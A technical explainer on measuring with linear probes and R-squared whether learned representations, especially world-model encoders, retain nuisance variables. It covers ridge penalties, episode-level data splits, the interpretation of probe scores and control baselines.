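# Measuring whether learned representations retain nuisance information with linear probes

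## What it means for a representation to keep or drop a variable

A neural network that takes in images usually does most of its computation on a vector of numbers much smaller than the image. The first part of the network, the encoder, produces this vector from an observation or a short history of observations. The vector is called the representation, or latent state, and written z. Its number of dimensions is the latent width. Researchers often call a representation abstract when it keeps what a task depends on and drops the rest. If they know which variables are irrelevant, they can test this with a linear probe, by fitting a linear regression from z to each of those variables and measuring how well it predicts them.

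For example, a simulated robot arm might have to bring its fingertip to a goal while a camera films it against a background that changes colour. The joint angles and the background colour both affect each frame x, but only the angles matter for how the arm should move. The angles are therefore a relevant variable, s, while the colour is a nuisance variable, n, because it affects the observation but not the task. One could recover the angles, but not the colour, from an abstract representation of the frame.

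*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds video backgrounds, shifting object colours and a moving camera to a standard set of simulated control tasks, while leaving the physics unchanged. The moving camera shows that whether a variable is irrelevant can depend on the stage of the model. An encoder must account for the viewpoint to work out joint angles from pixels, but once it has the angles, nothing later in the model needs the viewpoint.

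### The ideal in terms of information

Mutual information, I(a; b), measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Achille and Soatto (2017) use it to define sufficiency and invariance in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. A representation z is sufficient for a target y when I(z; y) = I(x; y), meaning that z contains as much information about y as the full frame x does. For the arm, y might be its position after the next motor command. A nuisance n is a variable that affects x but is independent of y, and z is invariant to n when I(z; n) = 0.

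That last condition is too strict for some datasets. If the background darkens whenever the arm points up, the joint angles carry information about the colour, and so does any representation that keeps the angles. A fairer requirement is I(z; n | s) = 0, which means that z adds no information about the colour once the angles are known. (If s and n are independent, this implies I(z; n) = 0.) *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) makes a similar allowance. In its model, x = g(s, n), the nuisance n may depend on the signal s, but given s it must be independent of the context used for prediction, such as earlier frames or actions.

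Abstraction in the discarding sense means both things together: z is sufficient for the target, and it carries no information about n beyond what s implies. (Some authors use the same word for a particular geometric arrangement of variables within z, which is a different property.) Achille and Soatto prove an inequality that connects the two halves. For a sufficient z,

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

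The right-hand side is the information z contains about the frame beyond what the target requires, and z cannot contain more information than that about any nuisance. An encoder that retains as little information about the frame as possible while staying sufficient therefore removes as much information about nuisances as sufficiency allows, including nuisances that nobody listed.

None of these definitions means anything until someone chooses a target. For example, Mikulasch and Zenke ran an experiment on Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images of objects under a coloured spotlight, with 11 known factors behind each image. In one setting the object's position, rotation and hue formed the signal, while the lighting and background varied at random. In another these roles were reversed, so an ideal representation for one setting would fail in the other. More generally, Millidge (2021), in *Towards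 a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, describes an abstraction as a summary that answers a chosen set of queries, so its quality depends on the queries. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, takes much the same view of world models, which are networks that predict how an environment changes, typically in response to actions. A state good enough for predicting observations may lack distinctions that matter for control, and one good enough for control may omit much of what is observed.

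The declared purpose can also differ from what training rewards. LeWorldModel, a world model from 2026, trains its encoder so that a predictor can forecast the representation of the next frame. A background that never moves is perfectly predictable, so this objective gives the encoder no reason to drop it, even when the declared purpose, such as moving an arm to a goal, makes it a nuisance. *MotionJEPA* (2026) describes a test in which a wood texture replaced the plain background of LeWorldModel's tasks. Planning success fell substantially, with the largest drops on PushT, a block-pushing task, and Reacher, the arm task of the running example.

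### Why people want nuisances dropped

Planning gives the most direct reason to drop nuisance variables. Many world models plan by measuring distance in the latent space. They encode an image of the goal, predict where each candidate sequence of actions would lead, and choose the sequence whose predicted vectors come closest to the goal vector. If z contains the background colour, two frames with the same pose and different backgrounds lie far apart, and no action can reduce the distance due to the background. To avoid this, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained encoders so that the distance between two vectors matches a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two situations behave for the purposes of the task. They tested the method on simulated robots in front of natural video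 and on a driving task with changing clouds, weather and time of day. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) applies the same metric to planning with recent world models.

A nuisance variable can make a model less robust by causing its representation to lose the relevant variable. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) added two coloured rectangles that slide along the edge of the image and never cover the task. LeWorldModel's success rate on Reacher was 0.07 with the rectangles, compared with a published 0.86 on clean images. On PushT, the rate fell from 0.96 to 0.01. This happened even though the model had trained on images containing the rectangles. A decoder trained to redraw the image from z could not redraw the arm at all, and the variance of z had shrunk from the equivalent of about 48 of its 192 dimensions on clean images to about 2.

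Their own model divides z into a part that the robot's actions influence and a part that they do not, and plans with only the first part. It reached 0.48 on Reacher with the rectangles and 0.61 on clean images, where it scored well below LeWorldModel. A model may therefore not need to drop a nuisance from the whole vector if it can keep the nuisance out of the part that the planner uses.

The third reason is generalization. A model trained on limited data may rely on a nuisance that happened to correlate with the target, and then fail on new combinations of the two. In *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019) trained digit classifiers on images rotated by one of five angles. The angle is the nuisance, and random guessing identifies it 20% of the time. The angle could be predicted with 33.8% accuracy from the best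 earlier method's representation and with 20.0% accuracy from theirs. Digit accuracy at the training angles was nearly the same, 97.7% for the earlier method and 98.1% for theirs. At 65 degrees, an angle neither model had seen, it was 69.6% for the earlier method and 73.2% for theirs. This gain is modest, and the comparison doesn't show that all of it comes from invariance, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

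Self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting one part of its data from another without human labels, may leave nuisance information in the representation, even though a common explanation for its success is that it discards whatever does not help prediction. Mikulasch and Zenke prove that under certain assumptions such training recovers the signal, but they note that nothing forces the model to discard the nuisance entirely unless the latent width is no larger than the number of signal dimensions. In practice people choose the width without knowing that number, so they need to measure whether the nuisance is gone.

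### Why nobody can check the ideal directly

There are two obstacles to testing directly whether I(z; n | s) is zero, and the first would remain even with unlimited data.

An invertible encoder preserves mutual information, so I(z; n) = I(x; n) however much it rearranges its input. For example, an encoder could output a single number between 0 and 1 whose first three decimals give the joint angle as a fraction of its range and whose remaining decimals give the background colour. An angle of 0.412 and a colour of 0.873 would become 0.412873. This number contains all the information about the colour, but a linear regression from it to the colour would explain only about a millionth of the colour's variance, and the colour would barely affect a planner that compared such numbers.

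Real networks can come close to this contrived case. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers networks without internal noise whose activation functions are strictly increasing, such as tanh. In these networks, the mutual information between the input and any hidden layer is infinite if the input is continuous. If the input is discrete, the mutual information is the same for practically every setting of the weights. Training therefore cannot lower it, so by this measure the network never drops anything. This holds even where later layers have fewer neurons, because arbitrarily small differences in the activations can carry the remaining information.

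Adding noise to the activations makes the mutual information finite and meaningful, but it is still hard to estimate. Goldfeld and colleagues built an estimator for noisy networks with a proven error bound, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For one of their plots the bound required 4 billion samples, though they found by trial that 4 million were enough. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that if a lower bound on mutual information is computed from N samples and holds with high confidence for every distribution, it can hardly ever exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. For a million samples this limit is about 33 nats, or 47 bits, which is plenty for a background colour stored in 8 bits but far too low for a video background that carries hundreds of bits.

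Estimators have improved since, but their results can still be unreliable. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared the main families on synthetic and image data in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, and found that each family beat the others in some set-ups. Nearest-neighbour methods, which take little compute, tend to break down in high dimensions, and methods that train a classifier to tell true pairs from shuffled ones struggle when the true mutual information is large. A researcher who got an estimate near zero for the background colour would still have to check whether the encoder had dropped the colour or the estimator was wrong.

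### Reading a variable with a linear probe

The way out is to ask a narrower question: how much about n can a reader of limited means extract from z? Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this a formal footing. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. In Shannon's sense it holds everything about the sender's plans, and to a reader who cannot break the cipher it is worth almost nothing. They fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use, and define the usable information from z to n as

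I_V(z → n) = H_V(n) − H_V(n | z),

where H_V(n | z) is the lowest average prediction loss (negative log-likelihood) that any predictor in V achieves with access to z, and H_V(n) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it equals R-squared, the share of variance that a linear regression explains, multiplied by the variance of n.

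R-squared thus measures exactly what a linear reader can use, and it is far easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues show that, for bounded data and weights, the error of the linear version shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. Unlike mutual information, usable information about a variable can increase when the observation is processed, as it does when a message is deciphered. An encoder can therefore make the background colour easier to read than it was in the pixels.

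Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They froze a trained image classifier, took the activations at each layer, and fitted a separate linear classifier to predict the image's label from them. They compared these probes to thermometers because a probe measures the model without influencing it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. No layer can add information about the label, so the error fell only because later layers made that information easier for a linear classifier to use. They chose linear probes partly because the image classifier's final layer is also linear, and partly because fitting a linear probe can't get stuck in a local minimum.

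In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the vectors by which language models represent words. In most of this early work, a high score was desirable because it meant that a model had picked up something useful. But Alain and Bengio observed that a probe can target any factor, not only the one the model was trained to predict. When that factor is the background colour, a high score counts against the model.

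*VJEPA* (2026) illustrates the basic procedure with simulated data, in which each observation mixes a known signal with a known distractor. An ordinary least-squares regression predicts the signal from the frozen representation, and the score is R-squared on unseen data. A high score shows that the representation keeps the signal but not that it drops the distractor, because a representation that stored both would also score highly. Testing whether it drops the distractor requires a second regression, which predicts the distractor from the same representation.

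Both regressions need the true value of the variable for every observation, which natural data rarely include. A collection of internet videos, for example, does not come with the exact joint angles of every arm or the colour of the light. In a simulator, these values are set before each frame is drawn. The Distracting Control Suite sets colours, camera position and background just before rendering, so exact labels for each nuisance are available without further measurement. A simulator also lets the experimenter sample the nuisance independently of the relevant variables. In natural footage the two tend to be correlated (outdoor robots work mostly by day), so a probe may predict the brightness of the background from information about what the robot is doing.

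## Fitting a linear probe and computing R-squared

Suppose a simulator has drawn the robot arm against backgrounds of random brightness, and someone wants to know how much of that brightness a linear regression can recover from the representation. Recent papers on world models get such a score in much the same way:

1. Freeze the encoder and decide which of the model's vectors counts as z. For LeWorldModel this is the encoder's output, a vector of 192 numbers.
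2. Collect pairs (z, n) by running the simulator, encoding each frame and storing the result next to the true value of n. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for each of three simulated tasks, using random actions designed to reach a wide range of states.
3. Split the data by whole episodes, typically 80% for fitting the probe and 20% for testing it.
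4. Standardize z by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers must come from the training episodes only, a rule that *World Properties without World Models* (2026) also follows in its probes of language models.
5. Fit a prediction n̂ = w·z + b. Ordinary least squares picks the weights w and the intercept b that minimize the squared error. Ridge regression also penalizes large weights, and the strength of the penalty has to be chosen without looking at the test episodes. *World Modeling through Spectral Alignment* (2026) tries 13 strengths between 0.01 and 10,000 on held-out groups of training episodes, then refits with the best one on all the training data.
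6. Compute R-squared on the test episodes.
7. Repeat with new splits and, if the budget allows, with newly trained encoders. New splits show how much the score depends on which episodes landed in the test set. Only retraining shows how much it varies between encoders that differ in nothing but their random seed. *Spectral Alignment* averages over five splits, while Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train four encoders for each condition.

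Splitting by episode matters because neighbouring frames are almost identical, and splitting by frame puts them in both the training and test sets. Velocity is a good test case because a single sharp frame cannot show how fast anything is moving. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no encoder working on one such frame at a time can represent velocity, except where position determines it. Yet an early version of the paper's test, which split the data by frame, gave a velocity R-squared of about 0.86. When whole episodes were held out, every velocity probe on four released LeWorldModel models scored slightly below zero. Position probes on the same vectors scored 0.94 to 0.98, so the procedure was working.

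The leak can be worse for nuisance variables, because simulators often draw them once per episode. If the background brightness stays the same for all 100 frames of an episode, anything that identifies the episode, such as the position of the goal, also identifies the brightness. With 100 episodes and 192 dimensions, a linear probe has enough parameters to fit a separate brightness value to each episode. Splitting by frame could then produce a high nuisance score for an encoder that had dropped the background completely.

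### The held-out and population formulas

On the test set, R-squared compares the probe's squared error with the error of always guessing the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ(nᵢ − n̂ᵢ)² / Σ(nᵢ − n̄)².

Both sums run over the test frames, and n̄ is the mean of n in the test set. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than predicting n̄ scores 0. R² has no lower limit because predictions can be arbitrarily bad. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use the same formula to score a world model's forecasts of its own latent states. They keep negative values rather than setting them to zero, which would raise averages.

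With unlimited data, least squares reaches a value that depends only on variances and covariances:

R² = Cov(n, z) Cov(z)⁻¹ Cov(z, n) / Var(n).

Cov(z) is the covariance matrix of the representation z, and Cov(z, n) is the column of covariances between each coordinate of z and the nuisance n. The probe's best weights are w = Cov(z)⁻¹ Cov(z, n). R-squared is the variance of the predictions these weights produce divided by the variance of n, so it is the share of n's variance that the probe accounts for.

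The formula shows what the score ignores. If brightness is measured in other units, so that n becomes an + c, the numerator and the denominator both grow by a² and the ratio stays the same. If z is replaced by Az + c for some invertible matrix A, the numerator becomes

Cov(n, z) Aᵀ (A Cov(z) Aᵀ)⁻¹ A Cov(z, n),

and the factors of A cancel. Rotating the representation, stretching some of its directions or shifting it therefore leaves the score unchanged. This property, affine invariance, also holds for least squares on a finite sample with more data points than dimensions, because the refitted probe makes exactly the same predictions. (Standardizing z therefore has no effect on a least-squares score. It matters only for ridge regression.) If A is not invertible, for example because it deletes coordinates, the population score can fall but never rise.

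R-squared depends on how widely n varies in the data. For example, a probe whose angle errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees gets an R-squared of 0.9996 if the test angles are spread evenly over 360 degrees, but only 0.52 if they are spread evenly over 10 degrees. A nuisance that barely varies in the probing data can therefore get a low score even when the encoder represents it accurately, which is one reason to sample each nuisance over its full range. It also helps to report errors in physical units next to R-squared, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider do with degrees and centimetres.

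### Angles, categories and several variables at once

Changing the target's units doesn't affect R², but a nonlinear change of target does. This causes trouble for quantities that wrap around, such as angles and hues, because a linear probe has to output very different numbers for nearly identical values, such as 359 degrees and 1 degree. Suppose that z contains a joint angle θ perfectly, as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, and that all angles are equally common. A linear probe for θ itself then has an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61, even though no information about the angle is missing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, saw this effect when they probed an image encoder for the skin hue of drawn faces. The predictions bent away from the true values at both ends of the scale.

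The usual solution is to fit one probe for sin θ and another for cos θ. Both probes would score 1 in this example. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then recover the angle from the two predictions with the two-argument arctangent, atan2, and measure the error along the shorter arc of the circle. The targets should repeat at the same rotation angles as the image. A plain square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its targets should be sin 4θ and cos 4θ.

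A categorical nuisance, such as which of five textures covers the table, should not be coded as the numbers 1 to 5, because that would treat the third texture as halfway between the first and the fifth. One option is to fit a separate linear regression for each category, with a target of 1 when the category is present and 0 otherwise. The more common choice is logistic regression, which predicts the probability of each category. Accuracy or the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) then replaces R-squared as the score. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance AUROC is 0.5, while chance accuracy depends on how common the categories are. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses AUROC to test whether a video-language model's activations reveal that it has seen enough of a video to answer a question. For natural footage, it holds out whole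 videos for the same reason that control experiments hold out whole episodes.

Some nuisances have several components, such as the position and direction of a camera. There are three common ways to turn their scores into one, and they can disagree badly:

- Averaging R-squared equally over the components gives each the same weight, whatever its units. *H-JEPA* (2026) does the equivalent with errors: it divides each component's squared error by a variance and averages over components, although its probes are small neural networks rather than linear ones.
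- Weighting each component by its variance makes the result depend on units. If one component has variance 100 and a score of 1, and another has variance 1 and a score of 0, the weighted average is 0.99 and the equal average is 0.5. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider weight by variance when they average over the coordinates of a latent state. There the coordinates at least belong to the same vector.
- Pooling all the numbers into one long list with a single mean, as *RAE-NWM* (2026) does for the latent states of a navigation model, counts differences between the components' averages as variance to explain. Take two components with variance 1 and means of 0 and 10. A probe that knows nothing except these two means has a pooled R-squared of 1 − 1/26, or 0.96.

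For nuisance variables, it is safest to report R-squared separately for each component, because an average can hide which components the encoder discards. An average of 0.5 could mean that the encoder partly keeps every component, or that it keeps one perfectly and drops another.

### A tiny encoding can still score 1

Affine invariance has a consequence that is easy to miss. Consider a representation with two coordinates,

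z = (s, e·n + d·ξ),

where s is the joint angle, n is the background brightness and ξ is random noise. All three are independent and have variance 1. The number e sets how strongly the encoder writes the brightness into its second coordinate, and d sets how much noise it adds there. The covariance of n with z is (0, e), and the covariance matrix of z is diagonal with entries 1 and e² + d². The population formula gives

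R² = e² / (e² + d²).

With e = 0.01 and no noise, the nuisance R-squared is 1, although brightness accounts for only 0.01% of the variance of z. Adding noise with d = 0.01 lowers the score to 0.5, the same as when e and d are both 1. The score therefore depends on the size of the encoding relative to the noise, not on its absolute size.

In the noiseless case, a linear probe predicts the background brightness perfectly, even though brightness barely affects distances in the latent space. Two frames with the same pose and a brightness difference of one standard deviation lie 0.01 apart, while two frames whose joint angles differ by one standard deviation lie 1 apart. The background would therefore have little effect on a planner that compares distances.

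Some researchers measure distances for this reason. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) compute the rank correlation between how far apart two frames are in the latent space and how much their true states differ. For LeWorldModel on Reacher, the arm task, this correlation was 0.01. The position probes in the velocity study by Zhang and colleagues scored about 0.94 or higher on every task, including Reacher. The two groups used different trained copies of the model and not exactly the same state variables, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But a variable can be easy to read with a probe and still have almost no visible effect on overall distances.

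### How ridge regression brings size back in

Least squares can use a tiny encoding because it is free to use enormous weights. To recover n from 0.01·n, the probe multiplies by 100. Ridge regression makes this expensive. It minimizes

average of (n − w·z − b)² + m|w|²,

where m is the penalty per sample. In the example with d = 0, the weight on the second coordinate becomes e/(e² + m) rather than 1/e. The probe then predicts k·n instead of n, with k = e²/(e² + m), and its score is

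R² = 1 − (1 − k)².

Most software adds the penalty to the summed error rather than the average, so a setting of α corresponds to m = α/N for N training samples. With α = 1 and 5,000 samples, m is 0.0002, and the scores are as follows:

| Encoding size e | Share of z's variance | Least squares | Ridge, m = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.56 |
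| 0.001 | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.01 |

All four representations contain exactly the same information about the background, since they differ only by an invertible linear map, but a fixed ridge penalty gives them scores from 0.01 to 1. For nuisance variables, this error makes an encoder look better than it is, because information encoded in small values appears to have been removed.

Kutluozen and colleagues compared DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels, with an untrained encoder that had the same architecture and random initial weights. They probed both for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes, using 5,000 training images. When they chose the penalty α by cross-validation instead of fixing it at 1, the untrained encoder's mean R-squared rose from 0.33 to 0.66, while the trained encoder's rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. They attribute the difference to scale. The untrained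 encoders' vectors had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the same penalty restrained their probes much more. Cross-validation reduced the apparent advantage of training from 0.55 to 0.25, which means that more than half of the original gap came from the fixed penalty.

Standardizing the coordinates only partly solves this. It works in the two-coordinate example, where dividing the second coordinate by its standard deviation gives the brightness unit variance. But suppose the encoder rotates the same output by 45 degrees, giving (s + e·n)/√2 and (s − e·n)/√2. Both coordinates now have ordinary variance, and after standardizing, the brightness still appears only in the small difference between them. With e = 0.01 and m = 0.0002, the ridge score after standardizing is 0.75 for the rotated version and practically 1 for the original. The rotated case is more realistic, because small signals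 in learned representations need not line up with single coordinates.

Cross-validation is a better remedy, provided that it selects the penalty separately for each encoder and each variable, and that the candidates include small enough values. With 4,000 training samples and a smallest candidate of α = 0.01, the probe's R² would be 0.999 for e = 0.01 but only 0.49 for e = 0.001. If cross-validation keeps selecting the smallest candidate, the range should include smaller values.

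### Too little data can raise or lower the score

A regression with many inputs finds patterns even in noise. If n is pure noise, unrelated to z, the average R-squared on the data used for fitting is

D / (N − 1),

where D is the latent width and N is the number of independent samples. For a representation with 768 dimensions and 5,000 samples, this is 0.15. An encoder that had discarded the background completely would seem to retain 15% of its variance.

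Held-out scoring removes this inflation but biases the score downwards. Weights fitted to noise in the training set add error on the test set, so for a discarded variable least squares scores about −D/(N − D − 1) on average if the latent coordinates are roughly Gaussian. In the same example this is −0.18. Ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty mostly avoids this loss by shrinking the weights towards zero, which brings the score close to 0. This explains why the velocity probes of Zhang and colleagues scored just below zero, no lower than −0.005.

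N is the number of independent samples, which may be far smaller than the number of frames. If the background changes only between episodes, a training set of 800 episodes contains 800 brightness values, however many frames each episode has. Changing the nuisance more often within an episode, or recording more, shorter episodes, helps more than adding frames to each episode.

Too little training data can make a variable look absent from a representation that contains it. *PhyLatent* (2026) fitted ridge probes for the physical state in Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves blocks, with different amounts of training data and the encoders held fixed. For LeWorldModel, held-out R-squared was 0.27 with 1% of the probe's training data, 0.69 with 10% and 0.74 with all of it. The full training set had at most 8,400 samples, so 1% was no more than 84 samples for a 192-dimensional vector. For *PhyLatent*'s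 encoder, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.87 over the same range, so the gap between the two encoders shrank from 0.34 to 0.13. When the score nearly levels off as training data is added, as it did here, that is good evidence that more data would not change it much. Without such a curve, a low nuisance score could simply mean that the probe needed more examples.

The penalty and the sample size also interact, because a fixed α weighs more heavily when N is small. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, retrained LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a task in which a dot moves between two rooms, and logged a position probe during training. Across two versions of the training pipeline the logged scores ran from 0.9305 to 0.9974, and one version looked about five points worse than the other. On the same 4,000 frames with the same probe settings, the two scored 0.9977 and 0.9971.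 Singh attributes the earlier gap to the small samples used during training, for which the ridge penalty dominated. (He had also recalibrated a normalization layer in both models before the second comparison, so the probe settings may not account for all of the change.)

### Negative scores and Pearson correlation

R-squared values far below zero usually mean that the test data differ from the data used to fit the probe. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, give an example from small language models trained on sequences of nested brackets. They used a ridge probe to read depth, the number of brackets currently open, from the model's internal vectors. On sequences like those used for fitting, R-squared was 0.44. They then fitted the probe on sequences that never went deeper than four brackets and tested it on sequences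 that reached at least eight. The mean depth rose from about 1 to about 5, and R-squared fell to −1.00, meaning the probe's squared error was twice that of always guessing the test mean.

Sharma and colleagues therefore prefer Pearson correlation, r, between the predicted and true values. It was 0.67 on familiar sequences and 0.38 on the deeper ones. They argue that it shows whether the probe recovers the variable without being distorted by the change of scale. An exact identity shows what the two measures have in common and where they differ. For any set of predictions,

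R² = r² − (r − σ_p/σ_n)² − (p̄ − n̄)²/σ_n²,

where p̄ and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions, and n̄ and σ_n are those of the true values. The second term is a penalty for predictions that spread too much or too little, and the third is a penalty for predictions that are too high or too low on average. Correlation ignores both.

On the familiar sequences, r² is 0.45 and R-squared is 0.44, so the penalties are close to zero. On the deeper sequences, r² is 0.14 and the penalties subtract another 1.14, leaving an R-squared of −1.00. If the whole penalty came from an error in the average prediction, the predictions would be off by about three levels, which is plausible for a probe trained only on depths up to four. Correlation doesn't reflect this error because it measures only whether the predictions rise and fall with the true depth. For estimating the depth itself,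 guessing the test mean would be more accurate than using the probe. The share of variance that the predictions track, r², also fell by more than two thirds.

Correlations also look more impressive than the corresponding R-squared values. For a well-calibrated probe, the correlation is the square root of R-squared, so a nuisance correlation of 0.3 means that the probe explains 9% of the variance. The difference is slight near the top of the scale, where Singh's position probe had an R-squared of 0.9977 and a correlation of 0.9988. Comparing a correlation with an R-squared can be seriously misleading in the lower range, where one hopes to find nuisance scores.

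An encoder may still represent a nuisance variable even when the probe's R-squared is large and negative, because the probe's old weights may no longer fit. When Kutluozen and colleagues moved a probe from one drawing style to another, R-squared fell to −58.8 for the trained DINOv3, although the predictions still correlated with the truth at 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other. Rescaling the probe's output on half of the new images raised R-squared to 0.16 and 0.31. Measuring how much a linear probe could read under the new conditions would require refitting all the weights on data from those conditions and testing them on further held-out episodes.

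## What a probe score has to be compared with

A nuisance R-squared is hard to interpret by itself, even when the probe is well fitted. Suppose the background tends to darken as the robot arm rises, and the correlation between the brightness n and the joint angle s is 0.6 in absolute value. An encoder that outputs only the angle keeps no information about the background beyond what the angle carries. A linear probe on its output still gets a nuisance R-squared of 0.6², or 0.36, because the angle predicts that share of the variance in brightness. If n and s were independent, the same encoder would score 0, and a score of 0.36 would mean that the representation had kept part of the background.

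### Correlated nuisances in practice

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, ran into this problem with simulated data. They divided the variables behind each observation into content, which stays the same between two views, and style, which may change. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an encoder recovers the content and discards the style if it is trained to give the two views similar representations while spreading representations out as much as possible.

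To test this, they mixed five content variables and five style variables with a small neural network, trained an encoder with a latent width of 5 on the result, and probed it for both. These are the scores of the linear probes:

| How the data were generated | Content R² | Style R² |
|---|---|---|
| All variables independent, all style variables change between views | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Same, but each style variable changes with probability 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
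| Correlations added within content and within style | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Style also depends on content | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The two high style scores have different explanations. In the third row, content and style are independent, so the 0.37 must come from style that the encoder kept. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' explanation is that correlated content variables take up fewer than five effective dimensions (a width of 3 was already almost enough to hold them), so the encoder fills the rest with style. In the fourth row, style is partly a linear function of content, so even a representation of content alone would predict some of it. The 0.78 combines this effect with that of retained style, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

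Their Causal3DIdent dataset of rendered images contains a similar case. An object's average rotation depends on which of seven classes it belongs to. For an encoder trained on pairs of views that differed in rotation, which made rotation a nuisance, linear probes scored 0.27 on each of the three rotation angles. For an encoder trained on views that differed only in hue, where rotation should have been kept, the scores were 0.26 to 0.27. Both encoders identified the class perfectly. The most likely explanation is that both kept the class and almost nothing else about rotation, which is the desired result only for the first encoder.

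### What the usual baselines rule out

The simplest baseline is to refit the probe after shuffling the labels, so that each representation is paired with some other frame's brightness. A control score well above zero would mean that the procedure itself produces high scores, for example because the test data overlap with the training data. Whether the control detects such overlap depends on how the labels are shuffled. Suppose the brightness stays fixed within each episode and someone has wrongly split the data by frame. Shuffling individual frames gives a control score near zero, so the mistake goes unnoticed. Shuffling whole episodes gives every frame in an episode the same wrong brightness, which a probe can still predict if it can identify the episode, so the control score is high and the leak can be detected.

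A probe trained on shuffled labels can also use any structure that the shuffle preserves. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes probes that read the current state of a task, such as the nesting of brackets, from sequence models. Its controls swapped whole label sequences between inputs, ten times for each probe. On the bracket task, control accuracy stayed at about 0.242, the accuracy achievable from position in the sequence alone, while the real probes scored 1.000.

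Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned about a different failure, in which the probe memorizes the answers. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve this task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

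A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's real-task accuracy was no better evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, since the network could have memorized almost everything. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorizes.

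Control tasks are still a standard recommendation, for example in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raised an early objection that the control task doesn't resemble the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best possible model for the control is a pure memorizer. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how hard the random task is. It is useful for choosing a probe and catching memorization, but it does not measure how much of a variable the representation contains.

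Full shuffles and random assignments don't control for correlated nuisances, because both destroy the relation between n and s. A restricted shuffle can preserve it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into a language model will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, so they use information besides position. For the robot arm, one could sort the frames into narrow ranges of joint angle and shuffle the brightness labels within each range. The shuffled labels would have the same relation to the angle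 as the real ones, so any advantage of the real probe would come from information about brightness that the angle doesn't provide.

**Untrained encoders.** Probing an untrained encoder shows how much information about a variable the architecture preserves without training. The amount is often large, as Kutluozen and colleagues showed with position probes, because random layers can preserve much of their input in a form that a linear probe can read.

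Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used untrained networks as a baseline to study how training affects irrelevant features. They drew images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained two older image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to recognize one of the three. Before training, a linear classifier could identify all three features above chance from the upper layers, and could identify colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The second set of images showed large letters made of small letters. From the same untrained AlexNet layer, a linear classifier identified each of the two letters with over 60% accuracy, against 4.3% by chance.

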